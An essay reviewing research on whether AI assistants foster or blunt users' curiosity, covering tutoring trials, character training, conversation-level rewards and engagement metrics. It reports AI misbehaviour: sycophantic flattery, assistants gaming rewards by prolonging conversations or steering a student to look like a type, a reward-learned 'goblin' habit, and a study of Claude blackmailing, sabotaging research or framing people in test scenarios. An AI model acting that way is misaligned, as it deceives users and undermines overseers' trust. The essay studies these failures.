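Unlike the Harvard students, the Socratic group also felt they had learned more. However, people who received any explanation, including those in the Socratic group, rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did, but they did not score reliably higher.

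The measure most relevant to inquiry for its own sake is whether people wanted to learn more about such equations. The Socratic group's average was 0.24 standard deviations higher, but chance could plausibly account for that (p = 0.055). The tutor also had features that a conversation about planets may lack. People tried each problem before the tutor asked anything, every problem had a known answer, and the tutor gave that answer after six replies if they were still stuck. The results therefore support asking a limited number of questions after someone has tried a problem, but they don't support answering every question with another question.

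Guided questioning has done less well in schools, where a tutor that relies on students to be curious helps few of those who aren't. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose slightly, by about as much as with Khan Academy's ordinary practice.

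*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial of LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, in which human tutors checked the model's messages. Students helped by LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor alone, though the margins of error overlap. But one supervising tutor recalled that LearnLM's questions often frustrated students, who "lost complete interest", so she overrode the model.

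The difficulty of the questions may explain why the same method interested some people and frustrated others. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) argues that a puzzle makes learners curious only when it lies just beyond what they already know. An assistant can judge this from a user's attempt at an equation, but it has much less evidence when a user remarks that the orbits are incredible.

### Interest after the help ends

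In the early 1970s, psychologists found that adding a reward to an enjoyable activity can weaken people's interest in it. Edward Deci paid some students to solve puzzles. Once the payment stopped, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children already liked doing. One or two weeks later, those children chose to draw about half as much as the others. Children who got the certificate as a surprise did not lose interest, so the researchers concluded that the promise had changed why the children thought they were drawing. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect and have since argued about how widely it applies.

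These results don't show that an assistant's help has the same effect, because help is not a reward. Like a certificate, though, a finished answer can turn thinking about a question into a means of getting something.

Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four studies, with more than 3,500 participants, to test whether people lose intrinsic motivation after working with AI. The American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted their summary of the results as *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*. Participants wrote emails, performance reviews or Facebook posts, or brainstormed ideas, with or without AI, and then did a different task alone. When people who had used AI moved to the second task, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same among people who had worked alone throughout.

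The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. But the drop in interest concerned the next task, not the subject the AI had helped with. After a good conversation about orbits, someone might find their email duller but still be just as interested in orbits.

How people use the AI also seems to matter. Penn State describes a study of about 270 professionals, which found that copying and pasting an AI's replies can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that giving people a passive role early in a creative task can make them less satisfied. By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when their teaching included AI. These findings are compatible if AI raises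 people's interest when it helps them do a task and lowers it when it does the task for them. However, no single experiment has compared these two uses on a question that people brought themselves.

Giving people answers can also affect how well they do alone and how long they keep trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. According to Asher and colleagues, students using a version that gave hints did not show this loss, but they learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

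In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they solved problems, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three. Everyone could skip problems without penalty. In a reading test, people who had lost the assistant solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while people who never had it solved 89% and skipped 1%. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, those who had lost the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others, but the difference in skipping (10% compared with 7%) could have been due to chance. The differences were bigger in the smaller experiment, but its rules for excluding people probably left the AI group with weaker participants.

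In the larger fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those participants later skipped 13% of the problems, while people who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Liu and colleagues caution that people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect existing differences between them. Skipping a fraction problem in a paid study is also weak evidence of lost curiosity, since few people were curious about the problem before using the assistant.

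### Exploring a subject for eight days

A subject that people chose to learn about is a better test. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) recruited people with some interest in nutrition and assigned them to learn about it for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search without its AI summaries. Participants kept a daily diary of how they looked for information.

| What people described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
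|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed with no specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Followed up with questions or links of their own | 37% | 28% |
| Followed a suggestion from the tool | 4% | 5% |
| Took away principles | 66% | 97% |
| Took away a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Ended dissatisfied | 12% | 11% |

People using ChatGPT wandered much less, but they pursued their own follow-up questions slightly more often. They seem to have gone further into what they had already asked about and come across fewer things they hadn't thought to ask. One participant asked how much of each macronutrient (protein, fat and carbohydrate) a person needs. ChatGPT treated this request for understanding as a task to complete, supplying a meal plan and then offering a grocery list.

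The ChatGPT group scored slightly lower than the Google group on the final knowledge test (11.6 points versus 12.9), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 40 people assigned to each tool, only 14 in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished. Mittal and colleagues also warn against treating the diary counts as precise, since people may not write down everything they do. Nutrition is also a practical subject, so the findings may not apply to subjects like prime numbers, which give readers little to act on in daily life.

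### Does an agreeable assistant undermine curiosity?

Mishra and Henriksen's *The Curiosity Paradox* (2025) argues that assistants can weaken the curiosity they appear to serve. It starts from Litman's distinction between pleasant interest, which it calls discovery curiosity, and the discomfort of not knowing, which it calls deprivation curiosity. It argues that training on people's ratings favours smooth, agreeable replies, which relieve this discomfort even when they are incomplete or false. Because the relief feels like insight, users seek it again and come to value closure over exploration, a pattern the paper calls the "deprivation curiosity trap".

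They present no new data and rely partly on Zedelius and colleagues (2022), who found that people high in deprivation curiosity were more likely to accept false claims and to say they recognised concepts that didn't exist. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the agreeable models more. Neither finding shows that using an assistant changes what sort of curiosity a person has.

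In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the claim that agreeable help creates certainty without understanding. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, each person guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a GPT-5.1 chatbot. All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule, but the instructions for choosing them differed.

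| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A calculation shows why even a careful reasoner could be misled. Suppose each sequence has three numbers up to 20, and someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers". The narrow rule allows 8 sequences and the broad one allows 1,000. If the chatbot draws at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Seeing it should raise the person's confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to about 99%. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the person's guess,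 it would have picked it under either rule, so their confidence should stay at 50%.

This is good evidence for one part of Mishra and Henriksen's argument, and it resembles what happened when ChatGPT kept finding support for Allan Brooks's theory of numbers. The harm seems to have come from examples that never challenged the guess, rather than from flattery. In a fifth condition, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to praise people enthusiastically but didn't tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. An assistant could cause this harm whether it was polite or blunt, and could avoid it by offering a case that the user's idea doesn't cover.

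The other experiments give the argument mixed support. Liu and colleagues' participants gave up sooner after an assistant had supplied answers, which is consistent with the trap, but that assistant was useful because it was accurate, not because it was agreeable. In Mittal and colleagues' diaries, people using ChatGPT browsed less but kept asking questions. The Socratic tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment was full of praise, telling one person "fantastic job!", yet people found its sessions more interesting than plain explanations. An assistant can therefore be encouraging and still keep someone's interest, if it leaves them something to work out.

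Nobody has tested the claim that a habit forms over time. In *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, Monosov (2026) offers a similar hypothesis for future studies, that repeated exposure to fast, easy answers may make long inquiries less attractive. A test would need to measure people's curiosity before and after months of use. Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, and the long school trial of Khanmigo measured test scores rather than curiosity.

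### Whether the inquiry was worth having

These trials usually measure test scores, solved problems and polished emails, which are little help in studying someone who wonders whether numbers exist. That person may think about the question for an evening, reach no conclusion and still be glad they thought about it, but a trial that scored correct answers would not record any benefit.

A few researchers have measured something closer to how much an activity is worth to the person doing it. *Too much, too little, or just right?* examines how different ways of sharing a task with AI affect "eudaimonic well-being", roughly a sense of meaning and growth. But its experiments concern buying a laptop and riding in a self-driving car, and hardly anyone would deliberate about those for the sake of deliberating.

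The method that Lepper and colleagues used with the felt-tip pens would suit idle questions better. Researchers could ask people to bring something they had wondered about, randomly assign them an assistant that answers, asks questions or does both, and see whether they return to the subject later when nobody is paying them. They would also have to ask each person at the start what they wanted. Otherwise, a parent who needed only one sentence about gravity for a child, and got it, would count as a failure for not returning to the subject.

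## Training an assistant to engage with ideas

The easiest way to make an assistant engage more with ideas is to ask for it in the system prompt, but the results are crude. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. It sometimes asked them when nothing was unclear, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

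Developers can also change the model itself. They can train it to have a curious character, or change the reward to credit a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

### Giving a model a character

Character training gives a model lasting traits instead of skill at particular tasks. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) outlines how the company did this with Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives". Claude did most of the remaining work:

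1. It wrote messages that people might send and that would bring out a trait, such as questions about values.
2. It read the traits and wrote several replies to each message.
3. It ranked its replies by how well they fitted the traits.
4. Anthropic trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on these rankings and used it to train Claude.

Claude wrote and ranked the replies itself. No person rated them, though researchers checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour. The rankings therefore depend on how the model interprets each trait. If it associates curiosity with exclamations, for example, it will presumably rank replies with exclamations highest. Anthropic gave no measurements of the result. It said only that many people found Claude 3 more interesting to talk to, and that character training might be part of the reason.

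*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version of the method that outsiders can inspect and repeat. The method begins with a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage is distillation, in which one model learns from another. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of messages in character. The student, a smaller model, answers the same messages without having seen the constitution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the teacher's replies more probable and the student's own replies less so, without a separate reward model. For each pair of replies, the student tries to reduce

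loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the student now gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of training, the term in square brackets is 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the teacher's reply by e² and divides the probability of the student's reply by e³, the term becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

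In the last stage, introspection, the student writes about the character it has begun to acquire. It answers each of ten prompts 1,000 times, including one that asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one of these, two sarcastic copies analysed watching paint dry in great detail. The student then trains on all 12,000 texts.

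Maiya and colleagues gave each of three small open models 11 characters, including poetic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones, but not a curious one. The researchers hope the method will eventually instil curiosity and open-mindedness, but their results show only how well a model keeps the character it was given.

The trained character persists fairly well. In one test, the original model answered a message, the trained model then responded to "Tell me more", and a classifier tried to identify the character from this second reply. The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 when they were trained without introspection. When models were told to drop any role-play, trained characters also persisted better, on average, than characters that came from a system prompt. This durability matters for someone who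 wants to think about a question over many messages, because they need the assistant to stay curious beyond its first reply.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, found the trained models' replies more coherent than those of prompted models in 57% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the model. It had also served as the teacher, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could introduce circularity.

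They also report that only the malicious character noticeably reduced general ability, but their figures show another loss. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.7% before training, 47.4% with the loving character and 47.9% with a character meant to tell hard truths for the good of humanity. The other two models showed no drop that large. Still, a friendlier but less accurate character would be a poor companion for someone speculating about time.

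Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing a model's manner more than its content. For instance, when someone asks where to buy steroids, the poetic version of Llama still doesn't name a seller, but it adds an image of rivers carving stone. Engaging with an idea depends more on content, such as noticing that the orbits aren't perfect.

Distillation could also make a curious assistant tiresome. The student's ordinary reply is always the rejected one, so the student learns to avoid plain answers. A parent who needs one sentence about gravity would get more than that, unless the constitution included an instruction to be brief in such cases and the teacher followed it.

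### Whether training carries over to new situations

A company can't train an assistant on every question that people might wonder about, so the training has to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations, though they looked at misconduct rather than curiosity. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

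| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data was very different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the tests, and it took about a twenty-eighth as much data. It also produced the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on scenarios close to the tests mostly improved the test scores.

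The quality of the replies made most of the difference. To prepare the advice, Claude reviewed each draft reply alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, then rewrote the reply. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

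Developers could try the same approach with curiosity. Along with lively replies about planets, they could train on replies that explain why a detail deserves a second look, or why a short answer suits the person asking. Kutasov and colleagues did not test anything like this, and curiosity may be harder to teach than avoiding blackmail, because blackmail is wrong in nearly every situation while the right amount of exploration depends on the user.

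*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on one topic sometimes changes how a model behaves on others. In this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and later training narrows down which of them the assistant is. Each training reply is evidence about the sort of character who would write it. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. If the account is right, training on thoughtful replies about orbits could make an assistant more thoughtful about numbers, and training on gushing replies could also give it other habits of people who gush.

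Other evidence is mixed. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and saw broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in the others they tried. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

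Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, is more pessimistic about current methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried several kinds of data that generalized poorly before arriving at their best. A company that trained a model on curious conversations about science would therefore have to test it on philosophy, history and idle remarks before concluding that it had become curious in general.

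### Scoring a whole conversation

Like most reinforcement learning, character training usually teaches a model from single replies. As Yang and colleagues explain, a training episode normally begins with the user's message and ends with the last token of the model's reply, when the model receives its only reward, one score for the whole reply. The episode doesn't include the user's next message, so this training undervalues a good question from the model, just as a rater who reads only one reply does.

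In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words, without giving all the details. One reply immediately supplied code that relied on several assumptions and was wrong. Another asked the user what they wanted. A judge that scored helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since the second contained no program. The question scored clearly higher only when the score included the next few messages, because the conversation that followed it produced working code.

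CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, gives each reply this kind of score:

reward for a reply = average of *R* over simulated continuations of the conversation

*R* = success at the task − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judged engagement

A second model, GPT-4o mini, plays a user who has a goal and continues the conversation from each candidate reply. The method scores the result against a reference answer, subtracts a penalty, scaled by λ, for the amount the user has to read and write, and adds a score from 0 to 1 that another model gives for qualities such as interactivity. Suppose three continuations from an immediate answer score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and three from a question score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The averages are 0.4 and 0.8, so training favours the question. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation, and Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns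 ahead was a good compromise.

They trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared them with the original model and the one they had only told to ask questions. The table shows one of the strongest versions, which kept learning from new simulated conversations as it trained.

| Task with a simulated user | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (overlap with a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
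| Writing code (passed the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving hard mathematics problems (correct) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Judged interactivity while writing a document | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline, with absolute gains of about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward already included a model's judgment of interactivity, so this mostly confirms that the training worked as designed.

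The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, an improvement on the original model's 16%. But it failed to answer clear questions directly 28% of the time, up from about 10%. This is a serious drawback for users who only want a fact, and people who compared replies in Borah and colleagues' survey most often preferred a direct answer.

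However, people liked writing with CollabLLM. In an experiment, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another said that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen to keep talking.

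Wu and colleagues did not test inquiry without a task. Everyone in the experiment had a document to finish, although writing a personal statement can involve a good deal of reflection, and the simulated users all had a goal too. The reward formula also doesn't fit such inquiry. If someone wonders whether numbers exist, there is no reference answer, so the first term disappears, and the assistant earns reward for keeping the conversation short and for seeming engaging to a judge. The penalty for length also stops growing once it reaches 1, so prolonging a conversation that is already very long would not lower the reward.

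### Paying an assistant to learn about its user

In a method often called CURIO, the reward for curiosity is about the person in the conversation. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, assume that each user belongs to one of several types, which the assistant can't see. After every exchange, a separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type. The assistant's bonus is the increase in the probability of the correct type:

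bonus = *p*(correct type, after the exchange) − *p*(correct type, before it)

This resembles the reward for learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed, except that the learning is about a person. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding accuracy at each turn instead of the increase in accuracy. The following example shows the difference, using two types of user and invented probabilities.

| Exchange | Probability of correct type | Bonus for the increase | Bonus for the level above chance |
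|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first bonus stops growing at a total of 0.45. The second has already reached 1.75 and grows with every further exchange, whether or not the assistant learns anything. Models that Wan and colleagues trained on the second bonus did learn to prolong their conversations.

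In the main experiment, the assistant taught a topic to a model playing a student who preferred either hands-on activities or another style of learning. The baseline was a model trained on whole conversations without the curiosity bonus. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to compare the lessons.

| Bonus | Better personalised than baseline | Better conversation than baseline |
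|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in the logarithm of probability | 74% | 58% |
| Level of probability at each turn | 63% | 41% |

All three bonuses made the lessons more personal, but two of them made the conversations worse in the judge's view. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the new method because the baseline's training preferences came from the same instructions as the judge's.

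Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus for increases in probability doesn't change which behaviour is best and only makes it easier to learn. But the theorem applies to a process that never ends, in which later rewards count for less. In a lesson that ends, the increases add up to the final probability minus the first one, so an assistant earns more by finishing the lesson better informed about the student. Wan and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by nine. Some of their assistants may well have learned to find out about students at the expense of teaching them.

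In one sample lesson on the circulation of the blood, the assistant finds out that the student likes stories and proposes a superhero who travels through the body. It promises adventures and a secret about the heart. The student says, "I think I'm going to remember this lesson for a long time," but the assistant never explains what the heart does.

Another version of the bonus rewarded the assistant for being certain about the student's type, whether or not it was right. Wan and colleagues found that this led to "controlling behavior". In one lesson, the student asked for stories, but the assistant kept insisting on hands-on activities, apparently because this made the student look like a hands-on learner to the model that estimated the type. An assistant trained this way could treat a user who mentions the planets as an eager explorer, and talk in a way that makes the user seem like one.

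CURIO could in principle help an assistant tell whether a user wants a fact, an explanation, something to puzzle over or company. But its bonus requires knowing the user's correct type during training, and only simulated users are labeled with one. Wan and colleagues also assume that a user's type stays fixed, but someone who asks for a fact may then want to explore the topic.

Wan and colleagues observe that enjoyment of the conversation becomes important when there is no clear task, and that encouraging users to share their ideas might increase that enjoyment. But they didn't test this. In their second setting, the assistant acts as a fitness adviser and has to work out which exercise plan suits a user, which is also a task with a correct answer.

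### The goblins of the "Nerdy" personality

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the odd results OpenAI got when it tried rewarding something closer to enthusiasm for ideas. ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful and wise mentor who is "passionately enthusiastic about promoting truth, knowledge, philosophy, the scientific method, and critical thinking". The prompt also told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

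In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its replies asked colleagues to check for those words too. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The models were using the words in metaphors. A single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming.

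The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy personality. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

A prompt that asks for playful language could account for some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but even a slight preference can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly.

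OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also multiplied in replies without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For instance, if they tripled from 1% to 3% of replies with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop helped to spread the habit:

1. The reward favours playful replies.
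2. Some of those replies mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples for it or a later model to imitate.
4. The model that learns from these examples produces still more goblins.

If the word "goblin" started in one reply in 1,000 and each round made it 50% more common, it would appear in about one in 130 after five rounds. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

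The persona selection account is consistent with the habit spreading beyond the Nerdy prompt. Marks and colleagues explain that training on a behaviour is weaker evidence about the assistant's general character if the prompt explicitly requests that behaviour. The Nerdy prompt requested playfulness but never mentioned goblins, so mentions of them could still count as evidence that the assistant was the kind of character who talks about goblins.

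OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, and told users who wanted them back how to remove it.

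OpenAI wanted a model that enjoyed knowledge and philosophy, but its training also rewarded mentions of goblins, which often went with a playful style. The model could mention goblins without doing any of the critical thinking the prompt asked for. Other signs of engagement could spread in the same way, such as saying "That's a fascinating question", comparing something to a dance, or ending by asking what the user thinks. These would be harder to notice than goblins because they are ordinary things to say. A company might welcome the extra questions, since users who answer them stay longer.

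The goblins also complicate Lindsey's remark about narrow generalisation, because a verbal habit spread from one personality to the whole model without anyone intending it, while Anthropic's deliberate attempts to shape character often changed little outside a narrow context. A phrase can be added to almost any reply, but finding the weak point in an idea, such as a theory of time, takes different reasoning for each idea. This may be why the appearance of curiosity is easier to spread than the judgment behind it, though one case at one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

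### Whether better rewards would solve the problem

A natural reply is that OpenAI simply had a faulty reward and fixed it. Other developers have fixed theirs too. Wan and colleagues rewarded increases in knowledge, which stopped their assistants from prolonging conversations, and Wu and colleagues made questions worthwhile by including what happened after them in the reward.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger support for this reply. In the study, AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvements held up on a new benchmark, in audits with several exchanges, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight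 hours each. Developers can therefore probably reduce an assistant's tendency to praise every theory of numbers.

But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measured, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try another. The goblins didn't show up in any of OpenAI's usual tests, and the company learned of the trouble from users' complaints, as it had with GPT-4o's flattery. To train an assistant to engage well with idle questions, developers would need a measure that distinguishes a useful objection from a stock phrase, and they can't rely on a judge model to provide one. Kutasov and colleagues tried using Anthropic's preference model to choose training examples of ethical behaviour. This worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had not misbehaved, because the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in those situations.

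Developers can at least test whether a reward gives higher scores to responses that merely sound interested. They could take an accurate explanation of orbits, add "What a wonderful thing to wonder about!" to one copy, and compare the scores. They could do the same with a closing question that would fit any subject. If the score rises each time, training will produce more of those sentences. OpenAI used essentially this method to identify the reward that favoured goblins, but the method only works for phrases that somebody thinks to test. OpenAI first checked for goblins because one researcher had happened to notice them.

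## Measuring intellectual engagement

A company that wants its assistant to respond well to curious users needs a way to tell good conversations from bad ones. It can easily record how long people talk, how often they return, how highly they rate replies and how many questions the assistant asks, but all four numbers can rise while the conversations get worse.

### What the easy numbers reward

Conversation length and return visits can misrepresent intellectual engagement. Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT would score highly on both, although the conversations led him to believe in a false mathematical discovery. Someone who reads two clear sentences about gravity, closes the app and thinks about the planets all the way home would score low because they had only one exchange.

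Length also doesn't show whether the user or the assistant prolonged the conversation. *Asking Forever* (2026) defines "turn amplification" as conversation that continues past the point where the assistant should have fully addressed the user's original query. This definition covers an assistant that keeps asking for details it doesn't need, but it also covers a user who hears about gravity and then asks why the moon doesn't drift off. Most inquiry consists of such follow-up questions. A fairer measure would count the messages users sent on their own initiative separately from those that accepted the assistant's offers or answered its questions.

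Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Human-centered AI* that with Copilot the company is "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* (Dastin, 2025) reports that the team focuses on the rate of successful sessions, which an AI model helps determine from the sentiment in anonymised logs. Suleyman said the rate had risen dramatically in four months but wouldn't disclose it. This is a better target than hours, but sentiment is a poor guide to whether an inquiry went well. Someone who believes they have made a discovery sounds delighted even if they are wrong, and dissatisfied users often don't say so.

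Ratings have a different weakness, which is that users may rate flattery above candour. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that a model's behaviour depends on which reward signals are used in training and how they are weighted. For the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. Suppose the older signals give a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the older signals haven't changed.

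*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before the launch, but that OpenAI went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ratings could also discourage an assistant from asking good questions, since people often prefer a direct answer.

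If a company measured engagement by counting the questions its assistant asks, it could raise its score by ending every reply with "Shall I go on?" Counting only curiosity-oriented questions would prevent this, but it would still include ill-timed ones, such as asking a parent at the dinner table what they are assuming about gravity. Borah and colleagues warn developers against using their work simply to lengthen conversations, partly because repeated probing can pressure people into disclosing private information.

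### Grading replies against published rules

An alternative to counting is to write down what a good reply would do and check whether the model does it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own rules. The test consists of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the company's *Model Spec*. Each conversation has a rubric describing what would count as following the clause in that case. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and confirmed that each rubric led to the same verdicts.

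The model under test replies to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. A reply with scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 passes, while one with 5, 5, 5, 7 and 7 fails, although both average 5.8.

By this measure GPT-4o followed the rules 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. They also expected some improvement, since the rules had changed after OpenAI trained the older models.

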